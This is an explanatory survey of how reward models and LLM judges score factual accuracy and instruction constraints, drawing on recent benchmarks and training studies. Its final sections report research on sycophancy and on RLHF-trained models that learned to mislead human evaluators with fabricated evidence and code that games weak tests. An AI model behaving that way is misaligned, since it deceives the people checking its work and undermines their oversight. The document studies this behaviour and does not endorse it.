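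Judges ranked answers less accurately as the number of constraints grew and when conversations reached four or more turns. One exception was a dip in accuracy on short exchanges with only one or two constraints, which the team traced to conflicts between system prompts and user messages. Judges were also less accurate at ranking answers from stronger policy models, probably because those answers were better and varied less. A judge that works well with today's policy model may therefore do worse with its successor.

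### Partly satisfied constraints and reworded answers

Some answers meet a constraint only in part, for example by giving sources for two of three required claims. For *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (May 2026) therefore had people label answers with one of three labels for each constraint: yes, partial or no. The benchmark has 141 instructions with 653 constraints. A small Qwen3 model wrote the answers, because a stronger one would have broken too few constraints to be informative.

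One instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter e. The answer is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The labels are yes for having two sentences, yes for correct grammar, and no for avoiding the letter e, which appears in "near", "lone" and "tree".

The researchers also tested whether judges give the same verdicts when an answer changes in ways that shouldn't affect them. A language model made small changes in wording or reordered parts of the answer. In this example, "glows" became "shimmers" in one version and the two sentences swapped places in the other. People checked the new versions and kept the 201 out of 282 for which every label stayed the same. Many of the rest failed because the instruction allowed no variation, such as when the whole answer had to be a fixed phrase.

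Macro-F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The last two columns show how often a verdict differed between two runs on the same answer, and how often it changed when the answer was reworded or reordered.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Differs between runs | Changes with the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 85.8% | 0.598 | 3.3% | 4.0% |
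| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.3% | 0.529 | 12.8% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 82.8% | 0.637 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning | 82.2% | 0.585 | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 80.9% | 0.616 | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.441 | 18.1% | 4.5% |

Accuracy is nearly useless here because the correct label is yes for 555 of the 653 constraints, so a judge that always said yes would score 85.0%. No judge beat that by a full point, and most fell below it. Macro-F1 separates the judges much better, since always saying yes would score only about 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest macro-F1, although it was less accurate than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

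Nearly every judge did worst on the "partial" label. When "partial" was correct, most judges answered "yes" more often than "partial". The benchmark has only 33 partial labels, so each judge's exact score on them is uncertain, but the same tendency to answer "yes" leads judges to miss violations in *IF-RewardBench*.

For most of the commercial models, a harmless change to the answer altered 4% to 7% of the verdicts. The researchers turned off the judges' sampling randomness for this test, so the altered verdicts came from the new wording or order. The changes corrected errors about as often as they caused them, so the effect is closer to random noise than to a bias for or against a particular phrasing.

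A little noise in the verdict on each constraint adds up over a checklist. If each verdict has a 5% chance of changing and the changes are independent, the chance that at least one of five verdicts will change is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A single changed verdict can change the ranking of two answers that differ on only one constraint.

For most judges, however, verdicts varied most between runs on instructions with just two constraints, not on those with long checklists. Lee and colleagues suggest that a longer list may divide the task into clearer questions, while a list of two can leave the line between "yes" and "partial" vague.

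### Why success on one constraint doesn't carry over to many

Policy models show the effect of adding constraints most clearly, because programs can check their answers. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 1,245 conversations of four to ten user messages. Each has one to three constraints from Pyatkin and colleagues' set, and the model's last answer must satisfy all of them. The team included a conversation only if a strong model could produce at least one fully correct answer in eight attempts.

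| Constraints in the conversation | Average share of answers that meet all of them |
|---|---|
| One | 33.4% |
| Two | 20.5% |
| Three | 12.5% |

These are averages over 14 models. The share of individual constraints that the models satisfied hardly changed, staying between 33% and 40%. Extra constraints gave the models more chances to fail without making each constraint harder to meet. If failures were independent, the decline would be even steeper. Xu and colleagues think that failures cluster because some tasks make every constraint difficult.

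The models satisfied constraints from the start of a conversation as often as those from just before the final answer, and conversation length made no detectable difference within this range. They hadn't, then, simply forgotten the earlier messages.

A judge also becomes less reliable at comparing answers as constraints are added. Suppose it checks individual constraints with 95% accuracy, makes independent errors, and prefers the answer that it counts as satisfying more constraints. If two answers are tested on a single constraint that only one satisfies, the judge must check both answers correctly to rank them properly, which happens about 90% of the time. If we add four constraints that both answers satisfy, the judge must make ten verdicts, and an error in any of them can change the totals. It then ranks the better answer first only about 78% of the time, even though its accuracy on each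 constraint is unchanged. Most of the other comparisons are ties, and the worse answer wins in about 3% of all comparisons.

Fully correct answers also become rare. If one answer in eight meets all three constraints, a batch of eight will often contain none that does. The judge must then pick the best flawed answer, and a test that always includes one perfect answer gives little information about how well it can do this.

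Compounding is only part of the difficulty, because a judge also has to find the constraints and match each one to the right part of the answer. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this difficulty in a benchmark where policy models write long documents from an outline. Each constraint applies to one section, so the judge needs to check only that section. Even so, the judge, the open model Gemma-4-31b, reached an F1 of only 0.73 against human labels.

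*LIFT* also suggests that constraints can interfere with one another in weaker models. The researchers kept the number of constraints in one section fixed and added more elsewhere in the document. With each step up in density, the section's score fell by an average of 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, and by 1.5% or less for the four strongest models. The experiment tested models as writers, not as judges, but a small judge that reads a long checklist all at once may have the same problem.

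Xu and colleagues also had three language models judge the same answers on 1,471 tasks with requirements such as tone, persona and scope. Any two judges gave the same verdict on at least 92.7% of the items that needed a judge. But each judge passed about 90% of items, so much of this agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.53 to 0.64. Changing the judge changed a policy model's pass rate by 5 to 9 points.

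The three judges still ranked the 14 policy models in almost the same order, because their disagreements largely average out over thousands of items. That makes the judges usable for comparing policy models. In best-of-N sampling, errors don't average out this way, because one wrong verdict can decide which answer the user gets.

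## What raises a reward model's scores on facts and constraints?

Developers have mostly tried to reduce these errors by training the reward model on better preference data, adding tools that check the answer, or giving a judge written criteria. Some projects drop the learned reward model and instead reward the policy model when its answers are verified as correct.

Changing the training loss has helped less. Several teams modified the loss of a 27-billion-parameter reward model built on Gemma 2, but Liu and colleagues found that none of the variants matched the original Skywork model's average across benchmarks. They also found that 16 of the 20 highest-scoring models on the first RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. For Skywork-Reward-V2, they therefore kept the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and focused on improving the preference pairs used for training.

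### People and language models label the data together

The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, many of them with unreliable labels. People can't check that many pairs, so the team used a small number of human labels to guide language models. About a million pairs went through eight rounds of this procedure:

1. A language model writes notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what the user probably wants, and how to judge this particular case.
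2. Annotators check some of the pairs and correct the notes. They may use search engines and language models, but they have to make the final decision themselves.
3. The team trains a reward model on the pairs that language models have labeled, and tests it on the pairs that people have labeled.
4. For each human-labeled pair, the team retrieves similar unlabeled pairs. It retrieves more of them where the reward model did badly.
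5. Several language models label the retrieved pairs and combine their votes. Their prompt includes similar pairs with human labels as examples.

The number of pairs retrieved in step 4 depends on p, the probability the reward model assigns to the answer people chose. If p is 0.5 or less, the team retrieves eight similar pairs. Otherwise it retrieves 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs when p is 0.6 and one when p is 0.9.

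People did not review the remaining tens of millions of pairs. The team kept a pair's original label if the best reward model so far agreed with it, and otherwise had language models decide. The team also screened labels with a second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs. This left 26 million pairs.

Skywork's previous 8-billion-parameter Llama model had scored 69.9 on Factuality and 42.5 on Precise IF, so the new one gained about 15 and 24 points. The new model scored 76.6% on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, compared with 67.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning effort, although o3-mini did much better on reasoning and coding.

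The data can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues trained seven models of different sizes on the same 26 million pairs:

| Base model | Factuality | Precise IF |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.2 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 60.9 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6 | 66.2 |

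Factuality scores rise steadily with model size in both families. Precise IF scores barely change until the last row, where they jump by 20 points. Qwen3 8B is about as large as the model in that row and was trained on the same pairs, but it scored 17 points lower, a gap too large to plausibly be chance on 160 items. So the curated data seem to help with facts in general, but only one model made the large gain on constraints, and it isn't clear why.

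### What the human labels contributed

In a test on an early version of the collection, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. By contrast, a model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues also compared curation methods, using a single round of the procedure. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models human-labeled examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with filtering without those examples.

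Human judgment alone wasn't enough either. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. With the notes as well, they raised it to 72.1, and with the full procedure, which included search engines and other tools, to 74.2. The data subsets in this comparison had already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain may not be real. The scores are averages over several benchmarks and don't isolate facts, but looking things up probably matters most when the better-sounding answer may be false.

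With this approach, the team has to pay annotators, run language models over millions of pairs and train on the result before using the reward model. Afterward, scoring an answer still takes only one pass through an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Some preference data teach facts better than others

Malik and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, training 120 reward models with different base models, settings and data. The two datasets were the Tulu mix, which has 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and Skywork's collection of 80,000 pairs, which predates the procedure above. The table gives the best run for each combination.

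| Base model | Factuality, Tulu data | Factuality, Skywork data | Precise IF, Tulu data | Precise IF, Skywork data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 74.3 | 62.9 | 35.6 | 37.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 72.6 | 63.2 | 33.1 | 39.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 72.4 | 60.2 | 35.0 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 69.1 | 60.6 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
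| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 75.4 | 62.5 | 45.0 | 38.1 |

The Tulu data gave Factuality scores 8.5 to 12.9 points higher with every base model. On Precise IF, neither dataset was consistently better, and each difference could be due to chance. Switching datasets probably made little difference there because few labels in either dataset depended on small violations of a constraint.

The Factuality gap could have causes other than better labels. The Tulu mix is more than three times as large as the other dataset, and Malik and colleagues report that training on only part of either dataset made the reward models worse. Some of the advantage could also come from learning to match GPT-4o's judgments, which were used in labeling the Factuality items.

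Choosing data for facts alone would also have lowered the score on Focus, the domain for on-topic answers. With the supervised Tulu model as the base, the reward model scored 93.7 on Focus when trained on the Skywork data and only 71.3 when trained on the Tulu data. Training on both kept most of each dataset's advantage, with scores of 73.3 on Factuality and 88.9 on Focus.

With both datasets combined, the choice of base model hardly mattered for facts. Reward models built on six different base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 72.0 and 76.4 on Factuality. On Precise IF, which tests constraints, the one built on the raw Llama 3.1 8B, which was not trained to follow instructions, scored 36.2, compared with 44.4 for the one built on the Instruct version. Malik and colleagues conclude that skills a model gains in post-training tend to carry over to a reward model built on it,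 but a difference of about eight points on 160 items is weak evidence of this for constraints.

### Correcting labels that favor false answers

The Skywork pairs may have lowered Factuality scores because some of them mark a false answer as the better one. An annotator might, for example, prefer a confident sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital to the bare answer "Canberra". Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) started from the same collection in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. They used GPT-4o mini to label each answer as factual or not, and swapped the chosen and rejected answers whenever only the rejected one was factual.

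The team used the pairs to train policy models directly, with direct preference optimization (DPO). In DPO, the difference between two reward scores is replaced by a margin m, which measures how far the policy model has shifted its probabilities toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The new loss is

loss = −log σ(β × (m − λ × d))

where σ is the logistic function and β scales the margin. The value of d is 1 if the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one false, and 0 if the two have the same label. Subtracting λ makes the loss larger on pairs that differ in truth, so training pushes harder on them.

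Ordinary DPO raised the rate of factually poor answers in five of the seven models tested. For Qwen2 7B, it rose from 18.2% to 23.8%. With the swapped labels and the new loss, Qwen2 7B's rate fell to 8.2%, and six of the seven models ended up below their starting rates.

GPT-4o mini both labeled the training data and graded these answers, which makes the figures less convincing. On TruthfulQA, which was scored without GPT-4o mini, the share of questions on which Qwen2.5 14B ranked the single correct option highest rose from 50.0% to 58.5%. The team also added synthetic false answers to the training data, so the gains can't be attributed to the swaps alone. Chaduvula and colleagues didn't train a reward model, but the swap would work just as well on a reward model's training pairs.

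### Training on truth can shift political preferences

Training on truthfulness data can also affect how a reward model scores things other than facts. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on several datasets of true and false statements, then had them score pairs of political statements on the same topic, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. The models tended to score the left-leaning statement higher.

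The preference was strongest on topics such as climate, energy and labor unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Political statements about climate often rest on factual claims, so a model trained on facts might score one side higher, but this explains the preference on labor unions less well.

Open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left, and the larger ones leaned more, so the truthfulness data can't be the only cause. Some of the lean may come from the base models, or from stylistic features that true statements in these datasets happen to share with left-leaning statements. A developer who tests a reward model only on Factuality wouldn't notice the shift, because that score doesn't measure political lean.

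### Checking answers with tools

A reward model can also get help at the moment of judging. RewardAgent, the system by Peng and colleagues that tests constraints with code, checks facts as well. A language model decides which checks a prompt needs, and the system adds the results to the score of ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model:

total = λ × base score + w₁ × fact score + w₂ × constraint score

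All three weights are 1, and a check that the prompt doesn't need is left out of the sum.

As a made-up example, suppose a user asks how long a Test cricket match can last and wants at most 40 words. Answer A says up to five days and has 35 words. Answer B has 60 words and better formatting, and says that a match is over in one day. RewardAgent would handle them like this:

1. **Routing.** The language model reads the prompt along with a short description of each available check. It selects both the fact check and the constraint check.
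2. **Finding the disagreement.** The fact-checking agent compares the answers and notes that one says five days and the other says one.
3. **Getting evidence.** It writes a query about the length of Test matches and answers it from a Google search or from the language model's own knowledge.
4. **Judging the facts.** It compares both answers with the evidence and gives A a 1 and B a 0.
5. **Checking the constraint.** The constraint agent extracts the word limit and runs a word-counting script on both answers. A gets 1 and B gets 0.
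6. **Adding up.** If ArmoRM gives A 0.10 and B 0.16, the totals are 2.10 and 0.16, so A wins although ArmoRM alone would have picked B.

RewardAgent looks up only the claims on which two answers differ, whereas older fact-checking systems look up every claim in an answer. This takes fewer searches, but RewardAgent can't detect an error that both answers share.

The equal weights are a rough choice. If A were true but too long and B were false but short enough, each would get one point from the checks, and ArmoRM's score would decide between them. The effect of a point also depends on the base model, because reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry formula have no common scale. One point could decide the comparison with one base model but matter little with another whose scores typically differ by five.

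Peng and colleagues tested the system on the knowledge questions in JudgeBench and the chat section of RM-Bench, including the hard comparisons, where style favors the worse answer.

| System | RM-Bench, normal | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 76.7% | 34.6% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 60.5% | 15.0% | 51.9% |
| RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini | 86.0% | 60.2% | 68.2% |
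| RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini and web search | 84.2% | 59.7% | 60.7% |
| RewardAgent with Llama 3 8B | 79.3% | 53.5% | 52.9% |

GPT-4o mini did much better inside the system than as a judge on its own, as it had with the code checks for constraints. Replacing the fact-checking steps with a single rating from GPT-4o mini lowered accuracy on JudgeBench from 68.2% to 52.9%. So GPT-4o mini often had the relevant knowledge, but used it only when the procedure directed it to the exact point of disagreement.

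Web search made the results worse. Peng and colleagues suspect that the retrieved pages contained noise or irrelevant material. Search engines seem to have helped Skywork's annotators, who can recognize a useless result and search again, but RewardAgent judges the answers with whatever it found.

Routing was another weak point, especially for the small Llama model. When the researchers picked the appropriate check themselves, the Llama version's accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 52.9% to 73.1%, while the GPT-4o mini version's rose only from 68.2% to 70.1%.

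RewardAgent also takes a lot of compute. If every step takes one call and the evidence comes from the model's own knowledge, a pair that needs both checks uses seven language-model calls in addition to ArmoRM's scores. Extra constraints and crashed scripts add more calls. The constraint agent covers only requirements that code can test, so it doesn't check whether a response follows a request for a formal tone.

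### Training a model on RewardAgent's choices

The researchers then tested whether the better verdicts were useful for training. A 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the cheaper Llama version of RewardAgent scored them. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trained the Zephyr model on these pairs with DPO.

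| Who scored the training answers | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | IFEval | CELLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 54.8 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 51.5 |
| ArmoRM | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 58.1 |
| RewardAgent | 55.3 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 65.7 |

TriviaQA and TruthfulQA test factual accuracy, and IFEval and CELLO test instruction-following. ArmoRM's choices raised the model's scores on three of the four tests but lowered its score on TriviaQA. RewardAgent's choices avoided that loss and raised the other three scores more.

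RewardAgent's advantage was smaller when the training answers came from UltraFeedback, the collection by Cui and colleagues, rather than from Zephyr itself. It still led on TriviaQA, by 55.1 to 52.5, and slightly on IFEval, but ArmoRM was about a point ahead on TruthfulQA and CELLO.

### Giving the judge written criteria

Written criteria can cover things that code can't test, such as tone. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, checklists (also called rubrics) worked well when people wrote them, but one written by a language model was far too strict.

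LMUnit, a judge from Contextual AI, rates an answer against short tests written in ordinary language, an idea borrowed from unit tests in software development. For the cricket question, one test could be "Does the answer give the correct number of innings?" The version built on Qwen2.5 72B had the highest Factuality score in Malik and colleagues' results and scored 54.4 on Precise IF.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from the unit tests. The Llama 3.1 70B version of LMUnit scored 84.6 on Factuality and 48.8 on Precise IF. Malik and colleagues' scalar reward model, built on a Llama 3.1 model of the same size, scored 81.3 and 41.9. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and the models were trained on different data.

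People can write the criteria for a benchmark by hand, but a reward model in use has to judge answers to millions of different prompts, so many systems have a language model write a new rubric for each prompt. Yue and colleagues tested this on RewardBench 2 and found that it often lowered scores. Qwen3-8B averaged 57.0 across five domains without a rubric and 50.6 with rubrics it wrote itself.

Averages hide an important difference between facts and constraints:

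| Judge | Rubric written by | Factuality | Precise IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No rubric | 52.2 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rubric-RM-8B | 43.1 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rubric-ARM-8B | 47.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.5 | 41.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No rubric | 69.1 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.0 | 56.7 |

Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM are models that other researchers trained to write rubrics. Every kind of rubric in the table lowered Factuality scores and raised Precise IF scores, and the same happened with the smaller Qwen3-4B. Precise IF has only 60 items, so any single gain there is weak evidence, but chance alone would be unlikely to raise the score every time.

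The likely reason is that the rubric's author sees the prompt but not the answers. The rubric can repeat a constraint stated in the prompt and draw the judge's attention to it, but its author hasn't seen the factual errors, which appear only in the answers. A rubric for the cricket question might ask for a clear comparison of match length, number of overs and scoring, and the answer that invents a "bat-smacking bonus" could satisfy all of that.

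Yue and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash sort 200 wrong verdicts from each domain by cause. In 34.2% of cases, the rubric lacked a needed criterion. In another 24.1%, its criteria were too rigid or didn't fit the task. The exact shares are uncertain because a language model did the sorting. Telling the judge to treat the rubric as a suggestion from an AI didn't solve the problem.

### One guide for a whole domain

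Their alternative is the "evaluation skill", the reusable guidance behind the large gains on Factuality and Precise IF. Each domain's skill is written once, from 100 labeled items. The judge first attempts the items without help. A stronger setup of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning turned on, then compares the attempts with the correct answers and proposes five judging procedures. The team tests these on the same 100 items, keeps the best two, and merges them to make a third. DeepSeek adds more specific principles to each of the three, and the version with the highest score becomes the evaluation skill.

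After that, the only extra computation comes from a longer prompt, while a rubric system has to generate new text for every question before judging can start.

A guide works well only on the kind of task it was written for. When Qwen3-8B judged Factuality items with a guide developed on Focus, its score fell from 52 to around 41. A guide written for a mixture of tasks helped stronger judges on JudgeBench but not the small Qwen models, which had trouble following its branching instructions.

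Missing knowledge also limits judges. Yue and colleagues built pairs of answers to medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark for health advice. Only DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged these pairs significantly better with a guide. Written criteria can put accuracy ahead of style, but a judge that doesn't know the correct dose of a drug still can't recognize a wrong one.

### Rewarding correctness directly

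For some tasks, developers can replace the learned reward model with a verifier function, a program that rewards the policy model for each constraint it satisfies and uses almost no compute per answer. Training this way can lower general answer quality, as it did in Pyatkin and colleagues' Tulu model, because verifier functions don't measure that quality. They also can't measure whether an answer is true.

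Facts need a different kind of check, such as comparing the answer with a known correct one. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined this check with the three-valued reward that *TIAR* analyzes, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a false one. They compared it with a binary reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else.

They trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), one of the methods that reward each answer relative to the others in its group. An answer's advantage determines whether training makes it more or less likely:

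advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group contains one false answer and one "I don't know". Under the binary reward, both get −1, so neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-value reward, they get −1 and 0, which average −0.5. The advantages are −1 for the false answer and +1 for the abstention, so the model learns to abstain on questions like this one.

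The scheme's 50% threshold for guessing therefore applies within each group. The scheme favors abstaining when a group has more false answers than correct ones and discourages it when the reverse is true, so nobody has to label which questions are too hard for the model.

The team trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on it and three other sets. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B when it could consult retrieved documents. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares of correct and false answers.

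| Training | Correct | False | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| RLHF | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% | 46% |
| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |

Wei and colleagues rank the methods by the share of correct answers minus the share of false ones. This equals the average three-valued reward, so the ranking favors the model trained on that reward. Someone who counted only correct answers would choose the binary reward. But the three-valued reward did more than make the model abstain more often. The model was right 70% of the time when it answered, compared with about half the time if it had abstained at random.

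The reward for abstaining affects how often a model gives false answers and how often it abstains. On CRAG, a reward of 0 led to 19.4% false answers and 24.0% abstentions. Lowering the reward to −0.5 increased false answers to 26.9%, while raising it to 0.5 reduced them to 15.8% but increased abstentions to 33.7%.

Wei and colleagues also tried giving the model a full point for abstaining on questions it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This lowered the score on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7. They think this happened because the model's knowledge changes during training while the list of hard questions stays the same.

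TruthRL needs training questions with known answers, and answers short enough to be simply right or wrong. A long explanation that is mostly true doesn't fit any of its three reward values.

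## Do people prefer the answers that these tests call correct?

In the benchmarks described so far, the better answer is the correct one, as determined by facts or a verifier function, regardless of what people think of it. But developers first built reward models to predict which answer people choose. Correctness and preference often agree, since few people want a false answer. They can differ when people don't notice an error, or when they notice it and still like the answer better.

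### Votes from Chatbot Arena

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, has a human preference set as well as five correctness sets. The preference set contains 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type any prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes come from 6,120 people writing in more than 121 languages, and the answers come from 20 models that were popular at the time. The team sampled the votes so that each model appeared about equally often, and removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations.

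The score is pairwise accuracy, with the user's vote as the label. Ties don't count, and nobody checks whether the user was right. The table shows these results next to average accuracy on the five correctness sets. The judges used the Arena-Hard prompt. Guessing would give 50% in both columns.

| Reward model | Picks the correct answer | Picks the voter's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 66.6% |
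| Claude 3.5, as a judge | 68% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, as a judge | 63% | 66.5% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 59.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 56.6% |
| Length alone | 46% | 59.8% |

Always picking the longer answer predicts votes better than three of the reward models in the table do, although it does worse than guessing on the correctness sets. Long answers often contain more information, so users who prefer them aren't necessarily mistaken. But reward models and judges that predict votes well seem to rely partly on length too. GPT-4o agreed with 67.7% of all votes, but with only 52.7% of votes for the shorter answer.

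OffsetBias shows the opposite pattern, ranking third on correctness but predicting votes slightly worse than answer length alone did. Its developers trained it on data meant to counter the biases of automated judges. A reward model that ignores length and polish will probably mispredict votes that were based on them.

The Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. For the nine scalar reward models in Frick and colleagues' main comparison, the correlation between the two kinds of score is about 0.7. Including the six results for language models acting as judges lowers it to about 0.5.

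### What lies behind a correlation of 0.89

Malik and colleagues report much closer agreement. Across 17 of their own reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.95 with PPE's correctness scores and 0.89 with its human preference scores. On those figures, a reward model that is good at picking correct answers should be nearly as good at picking the ones people prefer.

However, Malik and colleagues deliberately made three of the 17 models bad, as a control, by training them on data with flipped preferences. The worst scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2 and 36.2 on human preference, both well below chance. Any two sensible tests will give such a model a low score, and a few extreme cases can produce a high correlation almost by themselves. The first row below gives the published correlations, and the other two are calculated from the published scores.

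| Reward models included | Correlation with human preference | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| The 14 not trained on flipped data | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| The nine strong models from the policy model's own family | 0.42 | 0.87 |

The nine models in the last row score from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, but only from 59.5 to 63.5 on human preference. With so few models, a correlation of 0.42 could easily be due to chance, and it drops to about −0.16 without the lowest scorer.

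One of the three bad models is another example of this. It scored 41.4 on RewardBench 2, 27 points below the best of the nine, yet its preferences matched 62.2% of the votes, compared with 61.8% for that model.

RewardBench 2 therefore predicts results on other correctness tests even among good reward models, but it gives little information about which of them best predicts votes. This doesn't prove that correctness and preference conflict, because the nine models had similar base models and training data, and their ability to predict votes may have differed too little for any benchmark to detect.

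### Voters who miss the error

People who vote for a false answer may do so deliberately or by mistake. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tried to find out what affects people's overall ratings. One group of crowdworkers rated answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they found important. Another group marked which of ten kinds of error each answer contained. The 900 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models.

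The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors, and errors in repeating information from the request, lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also found facts hard to judge. Their agreement was 0.94 for refusals but 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

As an attention check, the team sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant, but their statements were no less true, and the instructions said to judge facts independently of the request. Crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in them. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer's quality, which then affects how they judge everything else about it.

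Tone had a similar effect. In another experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. They checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared their results with the crowdworkers' judgments. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers.

The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Crowdworkers, however, thought the cautious answers had more errors. The researchers knew what they were looking for when they checked, so their labels aren't fully independent.

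Answers that seemed more assertive also tended to get higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This could partly be because better answers sound surer. But if people like an assertive tone for its own sake, a confident false answer gets a higher rating both for its tone and because readers are less likely to notice the error. Preference data built from such ratings would help explain why reward models penalize hedging.

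People may also choose an answer because it agrees with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that both people and preference models (another name for reward models) sometimes chose a sycophantic answer over a correct one, and that optimizing a model for preferences can make it less truthful. But the model in their tests with people had been prompted to deceive, so those tests don't show whether ordinary training would produce answers that mislead people.

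### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, without telling any model to deceive. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters with PPO, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. People then judged whether answers from before and after training were correct, without knowing which were which.

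For each question, the model picked one of two options and argued for it. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. The ten programming evaluators, students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

The team trained the question-answering model against two reward models in separate runs. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes, the same kind of data as PPE's human preference set. For programming, the team imitated a hasty human check by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

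| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions | People's verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | Two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval is the share of all answers that evaluators accepted as correct. It rose in every case, while the share that really was correct barely changed. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare results on the same problems. After the model was trained on people's verdicts, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than random guessing.

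The evaluators didn't put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). But the trained question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and was less likely to contradict itself. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator thought to write.

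When the team rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the choice of reward caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The models were small by current standards, and the tasks were hard to check in the time allowed. The effect may be weaker for claims that readers can look up in seconds. But these evaluators were paid to find errors. Chatbot Arena voters have no such incentive and may not check the facts at all.

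### How much does a broken constraint matter to users?

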